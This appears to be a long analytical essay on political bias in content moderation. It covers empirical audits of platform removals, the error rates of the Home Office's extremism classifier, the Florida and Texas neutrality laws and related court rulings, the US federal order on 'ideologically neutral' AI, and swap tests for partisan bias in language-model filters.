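Another way to look for bias is to compare posts that differ only in their politics. In *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020) tried this with 84,068 comments on 258 political YouTube videos. They collected the comments in January 2018, checked again in June, and counted any that had disappeared as moderated.

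Comments under right-leaning videos disappeared more often than those under left-leaning videos. The researchers then used each comment's other features to estimate how likely it was to sit under a left- or right-leaning video, and compared comments with similar estimates. After this matching, the difference between left and right was no longer statistically significant.

They matched on features including swear words, the video's dislikes, fact-checkers' verdicts and the video's "extremeness". They called a video extreme if its publisher scored beyond 0.5 in either direction on a left-right scale from −1 to 1. Their reason was that extreme videos are more likely to call for violence or spread conspiracy theories. But this score measures distance from the political centre, and being far from the centre doesn't break a rule.

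Suppose YouTube removes 10% of comments under videos far from the centre and 2% of all others, regardless of what the comments say. If 30% of the right's comments and 10% of the left's are under such videos, YouTube removes 4.4% of the right's comments and 2.8% of the left's. Matching comments by how extreme their videos are eliminates this gap, because the removal rates are equal within each kind of video. Someone who thinks unusual opinions deserve the same treatment as ordinary ones will say that the matching has hidden the bias. *Bias Misperceived* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2019) did report, from the same data, that comments were more likely to be removed if the video's channel was ideologically extreme. Matching on dislikes raises a similar problem, because the dislikes may come from political opponents.

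The study also used the video's politics rather than the commenter's, and some people delete their own comments. The researchers simulated self-deletion, biased fact-checkers and different cut-offs for extremeness. Their result mostly held, and in the most extreme scenarios it swung against the left as well as the right.

Platforms can also hide posts without removing them. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) examined whether TikTok quietly limits the reach of one side on three contested topics. It reports no evidence of moderate or large suppression of accounts. The researchers calculated how large an effect their data could have revealed, which makes the result more informative than a simple failure to find suppression, but small effects remain possible.

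A gap in reach can also favour the right. *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform "Censorship"?* (Macpherson, 2025), a review for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, cites a 2021 Twitter study which found that the site's ranking software boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. Twitter couldn't tell whether this was due to the software's design or the way people used the site. Macpherson attributes conservatives' higher rate of sanctions to their conduct. If conduct can explain that gap, it might also explain conservatives' extra reach, so the extra reach isn't enough to show favouritism.

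### Violations that stay up

A filter can also be biased in what it misses. To measure this, researchers need the posts a platform left up as well as those it took down. Tonneau and colleagues had both because they used a copy of all public tweets from one day in September 2022, each collected about ten minutes after it was posted.

Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. They had disappeared only slightly more often than other tweets, and violent ones no more often than the rest. Twitter was much better at removing scams, which were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets. The researchers didn't compare political parties, but their result shows how much room there can be for uneven enforcement.

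Suppose supporters of two parties each write 1,000 posts that break the rules, and moderators look mainly at posts that users report. Party B's supporters report more posts, so the moderators remove 300 of party A's violations and 100 of party B's. Every removal is correct, so an auditor who checked only the removed posts would miss that the moderators were three times as likely to remove party A's violations.

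Better software wouldn't have solved the problem by itself. Tonneau and colleagues found that no model they tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, could catch most hateful tweets without also flagging many innocent ones. But the best conventional classifiers ranked about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% by score, so a platform could use them to decide what moderators read first. On the video service Twitch, researchers used bots to send test messages to the automatic filter. At its strictest setting, it flagged only 22% of hateful content, according to *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025).

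Platforms wrongly remove some posts and wrongly leave others up. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes that people in the European Union brought against social media companies between April 2025 and March 2026. The centre's reviewers disagreed with 22 of 36 removals under rules on dangerous organisations and individuals, and with 1,006 of 1,433 decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech.

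Like YouTube's appeal figures, these aren't error rates for the platforms as a whole. The companies also supplied the disputed material in fewer than 3,000 of more than 10,000 cases. Because the Appeals Centre applies the platforms' own policies, some of its reversals may show only that two careful readers understood the same rule differently. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, which isn't an overall error rate either.

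### Europe's public record of removals

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to send an explanation of each moderation decision to a public database, which should make political audits much easier. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion of these records from the eight largest social media platforms, covering March to October 2024, a period that included the European Parliament elections.

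Researchers found no meaningful change in moderation around the elections, though several platforms had told regulators that they took special measures. LinkedIn was an exception. In September it removed a batch of comments for election misinformation, about 45 days after users posted them. The platforms may have done little, or they may have taken steps that the database doesn't record. On average, the platforms put 41% of decisions in a single vague category that covers matters as different as nudity and forbidden goods.

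Some records are hard to believe. X reported no delay between publishing a post and removing it, yet also reported that 99% of its moderation was purely manual. TikTok submitted more than 12,000 records that listed content as moderated before it was published.

Accurate records wouldn't settle the question of political bias either. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, explain that the database omits the moderated posts to protect privacy, so nobody can check whether a removal was right. They cite an estimate that over 99.8% of records refer to a platform's own terms rather than to a law. Platforms must also choose one of 17 categories, none of them called extremism. A platform that removes a call to attack a polling station could file it under violence, public security, harmful speech or elections. It could also choose "other violation" of its terms, since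 breaking any of its rules breaks its terms. A rise in one category may therefore mean only that a company has started filing its removals differently.

### Where context decides

Wrongful removals often involve people who show extremist material to document or oppose it. The best-known example is YouTube's removal of atrocity videos from Syria. Eliot Higgins, who founded the investigative website Bellingcat, also lost videos when YouTube's software misclassified his research as extremist material, as Channel 4's *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists* reports. Higgins suspected that features such as black flags had triggered the software.

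Even a filter that correctly identifies an extremist group's war footage may destroy evidence by deleting it. Higgins pointed out that some groups in Syria are plainly extremist but also post videos that help investigators. The platform could keep private copies for investigators, but the policy would have to provide for that.

Filters can mistake counter-speech, which answers or exposes hateful speech, for hate speech when it quotes the words it opposes. Tonneau and colleagues examined the non-hateful tweets that their classifiers scored highest for hate and found that some quoted hateful language without endorsing it. They also cite research in which both people and software silenced users who were describing their own encounters with racism. Such errors don't necessarily favour a party, but they most affect people who write about extremism, including its targets.

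For Arabic speakers, poor software adds to the problem. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation's *Addressing “Lawful but Awful” Content* (2026) reports that Meta's software acted on Arabic posts at a lower confidence threshold than on Hebrew ones. It attributes more than 1,000 removals of Palestinian material to this difference, citing a Human Rights Watch report. A collection of cases can't show how often such removals happen, or how many a higher threshold would have prevented.

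Different thresholds for different languages are more direct evidence of unequal treatment than different suspension rates, because two posts with the same score can be treated differently depending on their language. A company might argue that it needs a lower threshold for Arabic because its software gives real violations in Arabic lower scores. It would then need to show that the lower threshold catches about the same share of violations in Arabic as the higher one does in the other language, without causing many more wrongful removals.

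Missed violations can also harm Arabic speakers. In simulations by Tonneau and colleagues, about 1,000 moderators could protect German speakers from much of the hate speech on Twitter, but similar protection for Arabic speakers took at least ten times as many because of the volume of posts and poorer detection. The platform's reported staffing didn't make up for either.

### The Home Office's classifier

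In February 2018 the British government announced software that could recognise Islamic State propaganda videos. The Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* said that the software detected 94% of the group's propaganda with "99.995% accuracy". ASI Data Science, later renamed Faculty, built it with £600,000 of public money. Faculty's *Flagging extremist content online* (2018) defines the 99.995% more precisely as the share of innocent videos that the software correctly leaves alone, which means it wrongly flags 50 of every million innocent videos.

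Whether that is a good result depends on how rare the propaganda is:

| Propaganda videos per million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 | 50 | 84% |
| 100 | 94 | 50 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 940 | 50 | 5% |

If 10 videos in a million are propaganda, about five out of six flags are wrong, even though the software misjudges only one innocent video in 20,000. The Home Office made a related mistake when it said that only 50 videos in a million would need human review. Reviewers can't tell which flags are wrong without checking the correct ones too, and Channel 4 reported that the Home Office admitted its figure was incorrect.

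A filter can be useful even if 84% of its flags are wrong. A reviewer would watch about 59 videos instead of a million and find nine of the ten extremist ones. Faculty calculated that a site with five million uploads a day would get 250 false alarms, which one analyst could check. The same filter would be much worse if it deleted videos automatically.

The published error rate of 0.005% is also imprecise, because the company tested about 100,000 files and so found at most about five mistakes. A count that small is compatible with a true rate of roughly 16 to 117 per million. Across that range, if 10 in every million videos were propaganda, between 63% and 93% of flags would be wrong.

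An average error rate over random videos doesn't show whose videos are wrongly flagged. John Gibson of ASI Data Science told Channel 4 that the company didn't know whether its software flagged footage of the Syrian war more often. If journalists and investigators posted 500 of every million videos and received 40 of the 50 false flags, the filter would wrongly flag 8% of their videos, even though its overall error rate was 0.005%.

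Despite these problems, the developers had a far easier task than anyone building a filter for extremism. Gibson said they concentrated on a "canon" of official or nearly official videos from the group's media agencies. The more than 1,000 Daesh videos they used for training were highly produced and apparently had a recognisable style. Homemade videos by supporters might not have counted. People who disagree about what extremism is can still agree on whether an agency released a particular video, because that is a matter of fact.

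Even with this narrow target, some cases were doubtful, such as similar-looking videos by other armed groups. Extremism has no official producer, house style or complete catalogue, so developers would have to ask people which videos are extremist and train the software on their conflicting answers. A filter for extremism would probably make far more mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of innocent videos, it would produce 10,000 false alarms per million, 200 times as many as the Home Office's software.

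### Unequal conduct or unequal enforcement

Suppose a platform removes 400 extremist posts by party A's supporters and 100 by party B's, and that all 500 really broke the rules. At least three explanations fit these figures:

| | Party A's violations | Share removed | Party B's violations | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal conduct | 2,000 | 20% | 500 | 20% |
| Unequal enforcement | 1,000 | 40% | 1,000 | 10% |
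| Some of both | 1,600 | 25% | 800 | 12.5% |

To tell which row is right, researchers have to count the violations that stayed up, because even a careful count of removals leaves them out. They need posts copied before the platform acted, as with the Twitter snapshot. The main obstacle is access, and a regulator could require platforms to provide such samples.

The count also needs a definition, which access to data can't provide. People of different parties can agree on what counts as a scam, but the dispute over the constitutional court showed that they may not agree on what counts as extremism.

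Researchers could still learn something by labelling the same posts under each side's preferred definition. If party A's supporters wrote about four times as many violating posts under every definition, unequal conduct would convincingly explain the removals. If the ratio were four to one under party B's definition and one to one under party A's, the evidence would support both sides' accounts, and collecting more posts wouldn't help decide between them.

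## Laws that require neutral moderation

In 2021 Florida and Texas each passed a law requiring large platforms to moderate neutrally. Supporters of both laws accused the platforms of favouring the left, though evidence of removals alone can't show whether enforcement is unequal. NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), trade associations whose members include the biggest platforms, sued both states. Courts have blocked the main parts of both laws for almost all of the time since, but judges hearing the cases have had to work out what neutrality would require a platform to do.

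### What each law demands

Florida's law, SB 7072, covers platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or at least 100 million monthly users. Its aim was to "combat inconsistent and unfair treatment of users", according to the Florida Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The central provision requires a platform to apply its moderation standards consistently among its users. The platform still chooses the standards, so it could ban praise of socialism, for example, as long as it applied the ban to everyone.

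Other provisions protect particular speakers. A platform may not ban candidates for office or use algorithms to rank posts by or about them. It may not remove or demote the work of a "journalistic enterprise" because of its content. The law also lets a platform change its rules only once every 30 days. If a new slang term for murder appeared the day after an update, the platform might have to wait a month before adding it to its rules.

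Texas's law, HB 20, goes further because it restricts the moderation standards themselves. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NetChoice v. Paxton*, platforms with more than 50 million monthly users may not moderate posts because of "the viewpoint of the user" or the viewpoint the post expresses. The ban covers removing posts, demoting them, and cutting off their advertising income.

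| Provision | Duty | Sense of neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, consistency | Apply the platform's own standards alike to all users | Neutral application |
| Florida, candidates and journalists | Leave their posts up, or leave their ranking alone | None, since it favours some speakers over others |
| Texas, viewpoint | Don't penalise a post for the view it expresses | Neutral wording and neutral application |

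Neither law requires neutral outcomes. A platform that suspended four times as many conservatives as liberals for spam would comply with both laws as long as it treated everyone's spam alike. So the laws would not satisfy people who regard unequal suspension rates as proof of bias.

### An extremism filter in Texas

Suppose a gunman murders several people at a party conference, and 1,000 users of the imaginary network post about it. Of these users, 950 mourn the victims, report the news or argue about the causes, and the other 50 write that the victims deserved it. The network bans glorifying political murder, so its filter removes those 50 posts.

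Those posts differ from the rest mainly in their view of the murders, so HB 20 would probably forbid their removal. The network could give up the filter and leave up all 1,000 posts. It could also remove all 1,000, because a ban on a whole subject treats every view of it alike, but that would delete news reports and posts of mourning too. The US Supreme Court's majority read the law in much the same way, and listed posts that support Nazi ideology or advocate terrorism among those that Texas would stop platforms from disfavouring for their message.

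HB 20 lets platforms remove unlawful expression, direct incitement of crime, and specific threats of violence against people because of characteristics such as race or religion, or because they are police officers or judges. The network could therefore remove "Bring rope" if the post was a call for a lynching. But under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish advocacy of violence only if it is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A post arguing that political murder is sometimes justified is usually lawful, so HB 20 would protect it. A platform in Texas would therefore mostly be unable to use a filter that ties extremism to advocacy of violence, which is the most promising way to make the definition precise.

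Designation lists would have the same problem. Meta lets users condemn a listed group but not glorify its violence, a distinction based on viewpoint. The exception for unlawful speech would help only a little, because US law bans material support for foreign terrorist organisations but not independent praise of them.

HB 20 would still allow some filters, such as a ban on posts that give a time and place for an armed gathering, because that ban applies whatever the gathering is for. The law also lets platforms help users filter what they themselves see, so the network could offer an optional extremism filter, or several with different definitions. People who disagree about the constitutional court could then each use their own definition, but the posts would stay up for everyone else.

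The law doesn't define "viewpoint", so it's hard to know how much further the ban goes. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a 2017 trademark case that "giving offense is a viewpoint", and a Texas court that took this approach could decide that platforms must allow racial slurs. A court could also read the word more narrowly and treat a rule against slurs as a rule about manners rather than opinions. The state's attorney general, who can sue platforms under the law, would be the first to choose between these readings.

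The Texas legislature knew about the problem, since it rejected amendments that would have let platforms remove Holocaust denial and posts promoting terrorist groups. When the platforms raised such examples in court, Judge Andrew Oldham of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, complained of their "obsession with terrorists and Nazis". He was partly making a procedural point, that judges shouldn't strike down a whole law because of its most extreme hypothetical uses. That caution is reasonable for a court, but posts by terrorists and Nazis are ordinary cases for anyone designing an extremism filter.

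### The Supreme Court's answer

The appeals courts disagreed about whether moderation is a form of speech. In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, held that it is, and kept most of SB 7072 blocked. In September the Fifth Circuit held that removing posts for their viewpoint isn't protected speech. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*, the court compared platforms to "indispensable conduits for transporting information" rather than to newspapers, whose editors have a constitutional right to choose what to print.

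The Supreme Court decided the two cases together in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices when they use their written standards to choose and arrange the posts in their main feeds, and that the First Amendment protects those choices. CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Online Speech* quotes the opinion's most direct statement on neutrality, that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

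The Court didn't strike down either law, because the trade associations had brought facial challenges, which attack a law as a whole rather than one particular use of it. To decide a facial challenge, a court must work out the range of situations the law covers and compare the unconstitutional uses with the legitimate ones. For example, a rule that is unconstitutional for Facebook's main feed might be acceptable for private messages or a payment service. Neither appeals court had established how far the laws reached or made that comparison, so the Court sent both cases back.

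Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the majority, considered a platform whose owners simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let a language model decide what is hateful. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has then made the choice. Under policy-as-prompt, a platform might instead give the model a 3,000-word policy with definitions and examples, in which case people have plainly made many of the choices themselves. A precise specification may therefore strengthen a platform's legal claim that its filter expresses the platform's own judgement.

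### Why courts reject vague laws

American courts can strike down a law for vagueness even if the government could have banned the same conduct in clearer words. The main reasons are that people need fair notice of what the law forbids, and that officials can enforce a vague law arbitrarily, for example by prosecuting only their opponents. Courts demand more precision when a law affects speech, because people who can't tell what it forbids will avoid saying things that are lawful.

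The vagueness doctrine restricts governments, not companies. A platform may ban "extremism" without defining it, and a user whose post is removed can't challenge the removal in court on the ground that the word is vague. But if a law requires the platform to apply its rules consistently, a court has to interpret those rules to decide whether the platform complied, which is harder when the rules are vague.

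Judge Robert Hinkle considered the doctrine in June 2026, after both sides had asked for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), he wrote that SB 7072's consistency rule and its rule about ranking candidates' posts were probably too vague, at least for some platforms.

Florida argued that the consistency rule is clear because it holds a platform only to its own standards. Hinkle accepted this reading but found that other parts of the law contradict the rule. Suppose an ordinary user, a candidate for county office and a large news site all post the same sentence glorifying a massacre. The consistency rule requires the platform to treat all three alike, but the provisions on candidates and journalists require it to treat the candidate and the news site more favourably.

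Hinkle's broader objection was that "consistency is often in the eye of the beholder". A jury might decide, long afterward, that a platform had applied a standard differently on two occasions. Under SB 7072 a user could then win up to $100,000 in statutory damages per proven claim. Hinkle said the law's fines and damages were severe enough to be reasonably compared to criminal penalties, and concluded that the rule at least invites arbitrary enforcement.

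In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, people with detailed guidelines still disagreed about roughly 6% of posts. If a platform's moderators disagreed that often, a second moderator would have decided about 60 out of 1,000 posts differently. If juries treated each of those 60 as an inconsistency and awarded the maximum, the platform would owe about $6 million, even though few moderation systems reach that level of agreement.

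It's usually clear which posts the ranking rule covers, but Hinkle called compliance "literally impossible" unless the platform shuts down. The rule forbids platforms to use algorithms that place a post by or about a candidate ahead of or below other content, or in a more or less prominent position, yet any feed with two posts must show one before the other.

Florida's lawyers answered that the rule requires platforms to show candidates' posts in chronological order. That is precise enough to program, but the law's text doesn't require it, and a chronological feed also places newer posts ahead of older ones. Hinkle acknowledged that Florida's courts might rewrite the rule this way, but they haven't yet. The rule's wording is fairly clear, but it fails as a specification because no program could satisfy it.

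### Can an algorithm be inconsistent?

Hinkle also noticed that two of Florida's arguments conflict. The state had argued that platforms make no expressive choices because algorithms decide what people see. But Hinkle wrote that a decision "made entirely by a programmed-in-advance algorithm" would be hard to call inconsistent. If Florida were right about the algorithms, its consistency rule would have almost nothing to regulate.

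The remark shows that "consistent" has two meanings. One is that the same input always produces the same output. Almost any fixed program meets this test, including one that removes every post containing the word "rope" and one that flags party A's posts at a score of 0.6 and party B's at 0.5. Under this meaning, a platform could comply by automating all its decisions, however badly or unfairly the software worked.

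The other meaning is that the platform treats like posts alike. A fixed program can fail this test. Suppose two users call for the same attack in slightly different words, and a classifier that removes posts scoring above 0.6 scores one post 0.61 and the other 0.59. It removes only the first. To call this inconsistent, someone has to decide that the difference in wording doesn't matter, and Watanabe's theorem implies that counting the features two posts share won't settle such questions.

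A platform's own rules can settle disputes over whether it treated two posts consistently, if the rules are exact. If a rule bans posts that give a time and place for an armed gathering, a court can check whether both posts do so. If the rule bans "extremism", the court has to decide what extremism is before comparing the posts. A law requiring consistent moderation is therefore only as precise as the rules it enforces. It also gives platforms a reason to adopt crude rules, such as lists of banned words, because these are easier to defend in court.

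Few real systems are programmed in advance as Hinkle had in mind. Florida's own expert witness, Ravi Bapna, told the court that social media algorithms "do not operate in a deterministic or tightly bounded manner". They adjust to what users do, and developers retrain them, so the same post may rank differently from one day to the next. An operator could make a removal filter much more stable than a ranking system by fixing the model, prompt and settings for a set period and recording them. Anyone who later suspected the filter of treating two posts differently could then run both through the same version.

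### Where the cases stand

Hinkle denied summary judgment to both sides. Florida's motion failed because the state had defended the law only by arguing that the First Amendment doesn't apply, and Hinkle rejected that argument. Algorithms may arrange much of a feed according to users' habits, but people write the standards that keep much other content out, and the First Amendment applies to the combination.

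The trade associations didn't win either. Hinkle found that several provisions are unconstitutional in a substantial number of applications, but the evidence didn't yet show that those applications outweighed the legitimate ones. The associations also brought a narrower challenge, limited to their members' websites when those sites curate users' posts. Hinkle considered this challenge "quasi-facial" because it concerned a whole class of companies rather than one company, so the associations faced nearly the same burden of proof. A single platform that complained only of vagueness might well have won without a trial. But the other claims were going to trial anyway with the same witnesses, and Hinkle thought it prudent to hear everything together.

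Atkins (2026), in *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial*, reported that the case would go to a bench trial, which a judge decides without a jury, in September. The court had earlier set the trial to start on 8 September. As of early December 2026, no judgment appears to be public. The parties were still following the original injunction in June, so the consistency rule and most of the other disputed provisions have never taken effect.

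The Texas case is at an earlier stage. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit sent it back to the trial court to find out how platforms' algorithms, automated tools and human reviewers work. The associations filed a new complaint in January 2025. That August, NetChoice and CCIA's *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) added a challenge to part of a second Texas law. The Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing at the end of November 2025, and no final decision seems to have followed. HB 20 was enforceable for 20 days in May 2022, after the Fifth Circuit lifted the injunction and before the Supreme Court restored it.

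### The case for a legal duty

Florida's most modest argument is that the consistency rule only asks platforms to follow their own rules. Users agree to those rules when they join and can reasonably expect the company to follow them. The state's lawyers also argue that the rule has a "readily discernible core", which recalls Hart's point about vehicles in the park. A moderator who removes a threat by a supporter of party A and knowingly leaves up the same threat by a supporter of party B is clearly being inconsistent, even if we have no theory of consistency.

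In passing HB 20, Texas's legislature declared that the largest platforms are common carriers, businesses such as railways and telephone companies that must serve all customers on equal terms. Its reason was the platforms' market dominance. Someone who loses a Facebook account can join a smaller network, but their friends, customers or voters may not follow. Florida also argues that the platforms are common carriers. On this view, a platform is no more responsible for its users' opinions than a telephone company is for its callers', so requiring it to carry those opinions doesn't force it to say anything.

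The Fifth Circuit added that Texas has an important interest in protecting the free exchange of ideas. One can accept this without believing that platforms favour the left, because a company that can decide what millions of people read might become biased later or change sides under a new owner.

In its 2026 brief, Florida makes a newer argument based on how feeds work. Its lawyers call user engagement the platforms' "north star". Bapna says the algorithms are more like mirrors than editors because they show people more of what they already like. If that is right, a law that interferes with ranking suppresses little of what the company was trying to express. Hinkle partly agreed, saying a platform that mainly shows people whatever keeps them online longest might have to accept regulation that a newspaper wouldn't, but a court would still have to examine the reasons for the regulation.

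### Replies to the case for a duty

In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit rejected the argument that platforms are common carriers like telephone companies, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice v. Moody*. Platforms have long enforced standards for what users may say, whereas telephone companies don't set such rules for callers. Florida had relied on older cases in which the Supreme Court let governments make shopping centres and law schools admit speakers they didn't want. According to EFF (2022), a digital rights group that supported the challenge, the court answered that expression is a core function of platforms but not of shopping centres. The comparison with telephones is still partly valid for private messages, which platforms mostly deliver without arranging them.

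Platforms' market power is a better reason to increase competition than to let the state judge whether moderation is balanced. The majority in *Moody* accepted that the private marketplace of ideas is imperfect, but thought it would be worse for the government to control its balance. A state that can define "viewpoint" or "consistent" after platforms have made their moderation decisions has more power over speech than any one platform, because it can punish all of them at once.

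There is also reason to doubt that these laws were neutral. In their amended complaint, NetChoice and CCIA (2024) objected that Florida's law covers Facebook and YouTube but spares Truth Social, Rumble and Gab, which have a different perceived political leaning. That is weak evidence, because a size threshold would also spare a small left-wing network. The statements of the law's supporters are stronger evidence. Hinkle wrote that the governor's signing statement and many legislators' remarks show "rather clearly" that the law was meant to curb the platforms' supposed liberal bias. This suggests that the justification for the consistency rule wasn't neutral, even though its wording is. Saunders (2025) reported that by May 2025 the state's own lawyers had acknowledged First Amendment problems with some of the provisions.

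In October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit allowed Florida to enforce a different social media law, which bans accounts for children under 14. According to the Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026), the court thought that law was probably content-neutral. A platform can check a user's age without interpreting anything the user has written, but it has to interpret posts to tell whether it is treating them consistently.

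The argument that platforms should keep their own promises holds up better against these replies than the others do. Its problem is mostly the remedy, because a platform facing $100,000 claims over individual decisions would be tempted to leave up doubtful posts or replace careful standards with crude ones. A duty to explain decisions and hear appeals, as European law requires, depends less on a jury's idea of consistency.

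### Neutral models as a condition of sale

The federal government has made a similar demand of the AI models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

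Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This rule is narrower than HB 20 in one respect, because it doesn't cover a model that leans to one side by accident. It can also permit a filter. Suppose an agency uses a language model to screen comments on its website and puts the British definition of extremism in the prompt. The definition contains political judgements, but the agency chose and can read them. A developer that trained the same definition into the model without telling anyone would probably break the rule.

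The order's wording isn't neutral, because the only dogma it names is DEI, which conservatives oppose. It counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI. If an official asks a model whether unconscious bias affects hiring, and the model describes research suggesting that it does, readers may disagree about whether the answer is truthful or dogmatic. OpenAI's instruction to "assume an objective point of view" caused similar trouble for the models Zhang and colleagues tested.

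In December 2025, the White House's budget office issued guidance that makes the demand easier to meet by mostly requiring documents and contract terms. Agencies must obtain a vendor's acceptable use policy, a technical description of the model, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They may ask for more, such as details of the system prompt or the results of bias tests. Under the order, if an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke its terms, the vendor must pay for removing the model.

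In practice, the federal demand is more precise about disclosure than about neutrality. Officials can easily agree on whether a vendor has supplied a document, but they may disagree about whether the model is neutral, and neither the order nor the guidance specifies a test score that would settle it.

A government has more freedom when it buys software than when it regulates what companies publish, so *Moody* doesn't decide whether the order is lawful. But that freedom has limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't require groups to adopt its opposition to prostitution in order to receive money to fight AIDS, because the condition reached beyond the programme the government was funding. An AI company could raise a similar objection if it had to change the model it sells to everyone, but the objection would be weaker if the company could satisfy the agency with a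 separate system prompt, which would leave other customers' answers unchanged.

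## Forms of neutrality that can be tested

Florida's consistency rule and the federal order on AI models both require neutrality, but neither specifies a test that a company could pass. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can be fully neutral, though developers can approximate neutrality. An operator who takes the title literally may give up on kinds of neutrality that it could readily achieve.

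### How strong is the impossibility argument?

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They find this paradoxical, because anyone who defends neutrality already endorses values such as tolerance and civility. The political spectrum has no neutral point, since moderates hold a position too. Doing nothing helps whichever side is stronger. Nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. Neutrality is also technically difficult, because people with biases write and select the training data, and random variation can slant a single answer even if a model's answers balance out on average.

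Most of these premises support a weaker conclusion than that neutrality is impossible. Without a neutral point, a chatbot can't give a neutral opinion on gun control, but a filter can still apply the same threshold to both parties. If inaction helps the stronger side, the filter's outcomes may not be neutral, but it can still be applied neutrally. Hidden intentions make neutrality hard to prove but don't make it impossible, and an auditor can compare decisions without knowing anyone's intentions. As for the technical obstacles, Fisher and colleagues themselves call the complete removal of bias an "unsolved research challenge".

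The point about tolerance is stronger. The researchers concede that neutral justification may be possible for people who accept that it rests on values like tolerance. In most moderation, this is a minor requirement. But an extremism filter often removes posts by people who reject tolerance, and the operator has no neutral reasons to offer them. The operator can look for reasons that supporters of every democratic party accept, but it can't be neutral between those parties and a movement to take the vote away from a religious minority.

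Fisher and colleagues propose eight approximations:

| Approximation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines to answer |
| Avoidance | It gives a related answer that sidesteps the question |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view |
| Output transparency | It labels a slanted answer as slanted |
| Uniform neutrality | It responds alike whoever asks and whichever side the question concerns |
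| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own politics |
| System transparency | Developers publish the system's known biases |
| Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different slants compete |

Several of these forms of neutrality suit chatbots better than filters. A filter can't stay out of a dispute by refusing to answer, because leaving a post up is also a decision. Presenting every reasonable view requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, which is what people already disagree about when they argue over extremism. Uniform neutrality is more useful to a filter's operator, because it leads directly to a test.

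### Swapping the sides

A swap test changes only the political side in a post and compares the filter's decisions. The method comes from work on classifiers that score comments for rudeness. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe one that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. They require that

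$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \varepsilon$$

for every text *x* and every swapped version *x′*, where *f* is the classifier's score and ε is the largest gap that the operator will tolerate.

Suppose the imaginary network tests this post: "Party A's councillors have had their last warning. Saturday noon, county hall. Bring rope." The filter scores it 0.63, and scores the same post about party B's councillors 0.58. At a threshold of 0.6, the filter removes the threat against party A and leaves up the threat against party B, even though the scores differ by only 0.05. The operator should therefore compare decisions as well as scores.

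One pair is weak evidence, because almost any change of wording can move a score. The network could run 1,000 such pairs and 1,000 control pairs that change something irrelevant, such as Saturday to Sunday. Suppose the decision changes in 60 of the political pairs and 20 of the control pairs. The filter then seems to react to party names. If 30 of the 60 changes favor each party, the filter is erratic but not partisan. If 45 favor party A and 15 favor party B, it is probably biased, since chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in 1,000 tests.

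*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) found differences of this kind when older language models rated how positive statements were, with different Austrian parties' names attached. The models rated a statement more positively when it carried the name of the Greens or the Social Democrats, and more negatively when it carried the name of the centre-right People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party. In an earlier study, human coders reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party, the two parties at the ideological extremes.

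According to *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by Huff and Lucas found that language models more readily classified a hypothetical incident as terrorism if the perpetrator was Muslim or right-wing than if they were Christian or left-wing. A platform that gave such a model a neutral definition of terrorism could still get partisan decisions.

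*Poli-Bias* (2026) swapped countries in legally equivalent scenarios about international conflicts. Two Qwen3.5 models treated the countries most unequally, partly because in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs they accepted a scenario about one country but rejected the premise when it concerned the other. The other models did this in at most 2.8% of pairs. A filter could have the same fault if it sent one side's doubtful posts to human reviewers and deleted the other side's, so a swap test should count referrals as well as removals.

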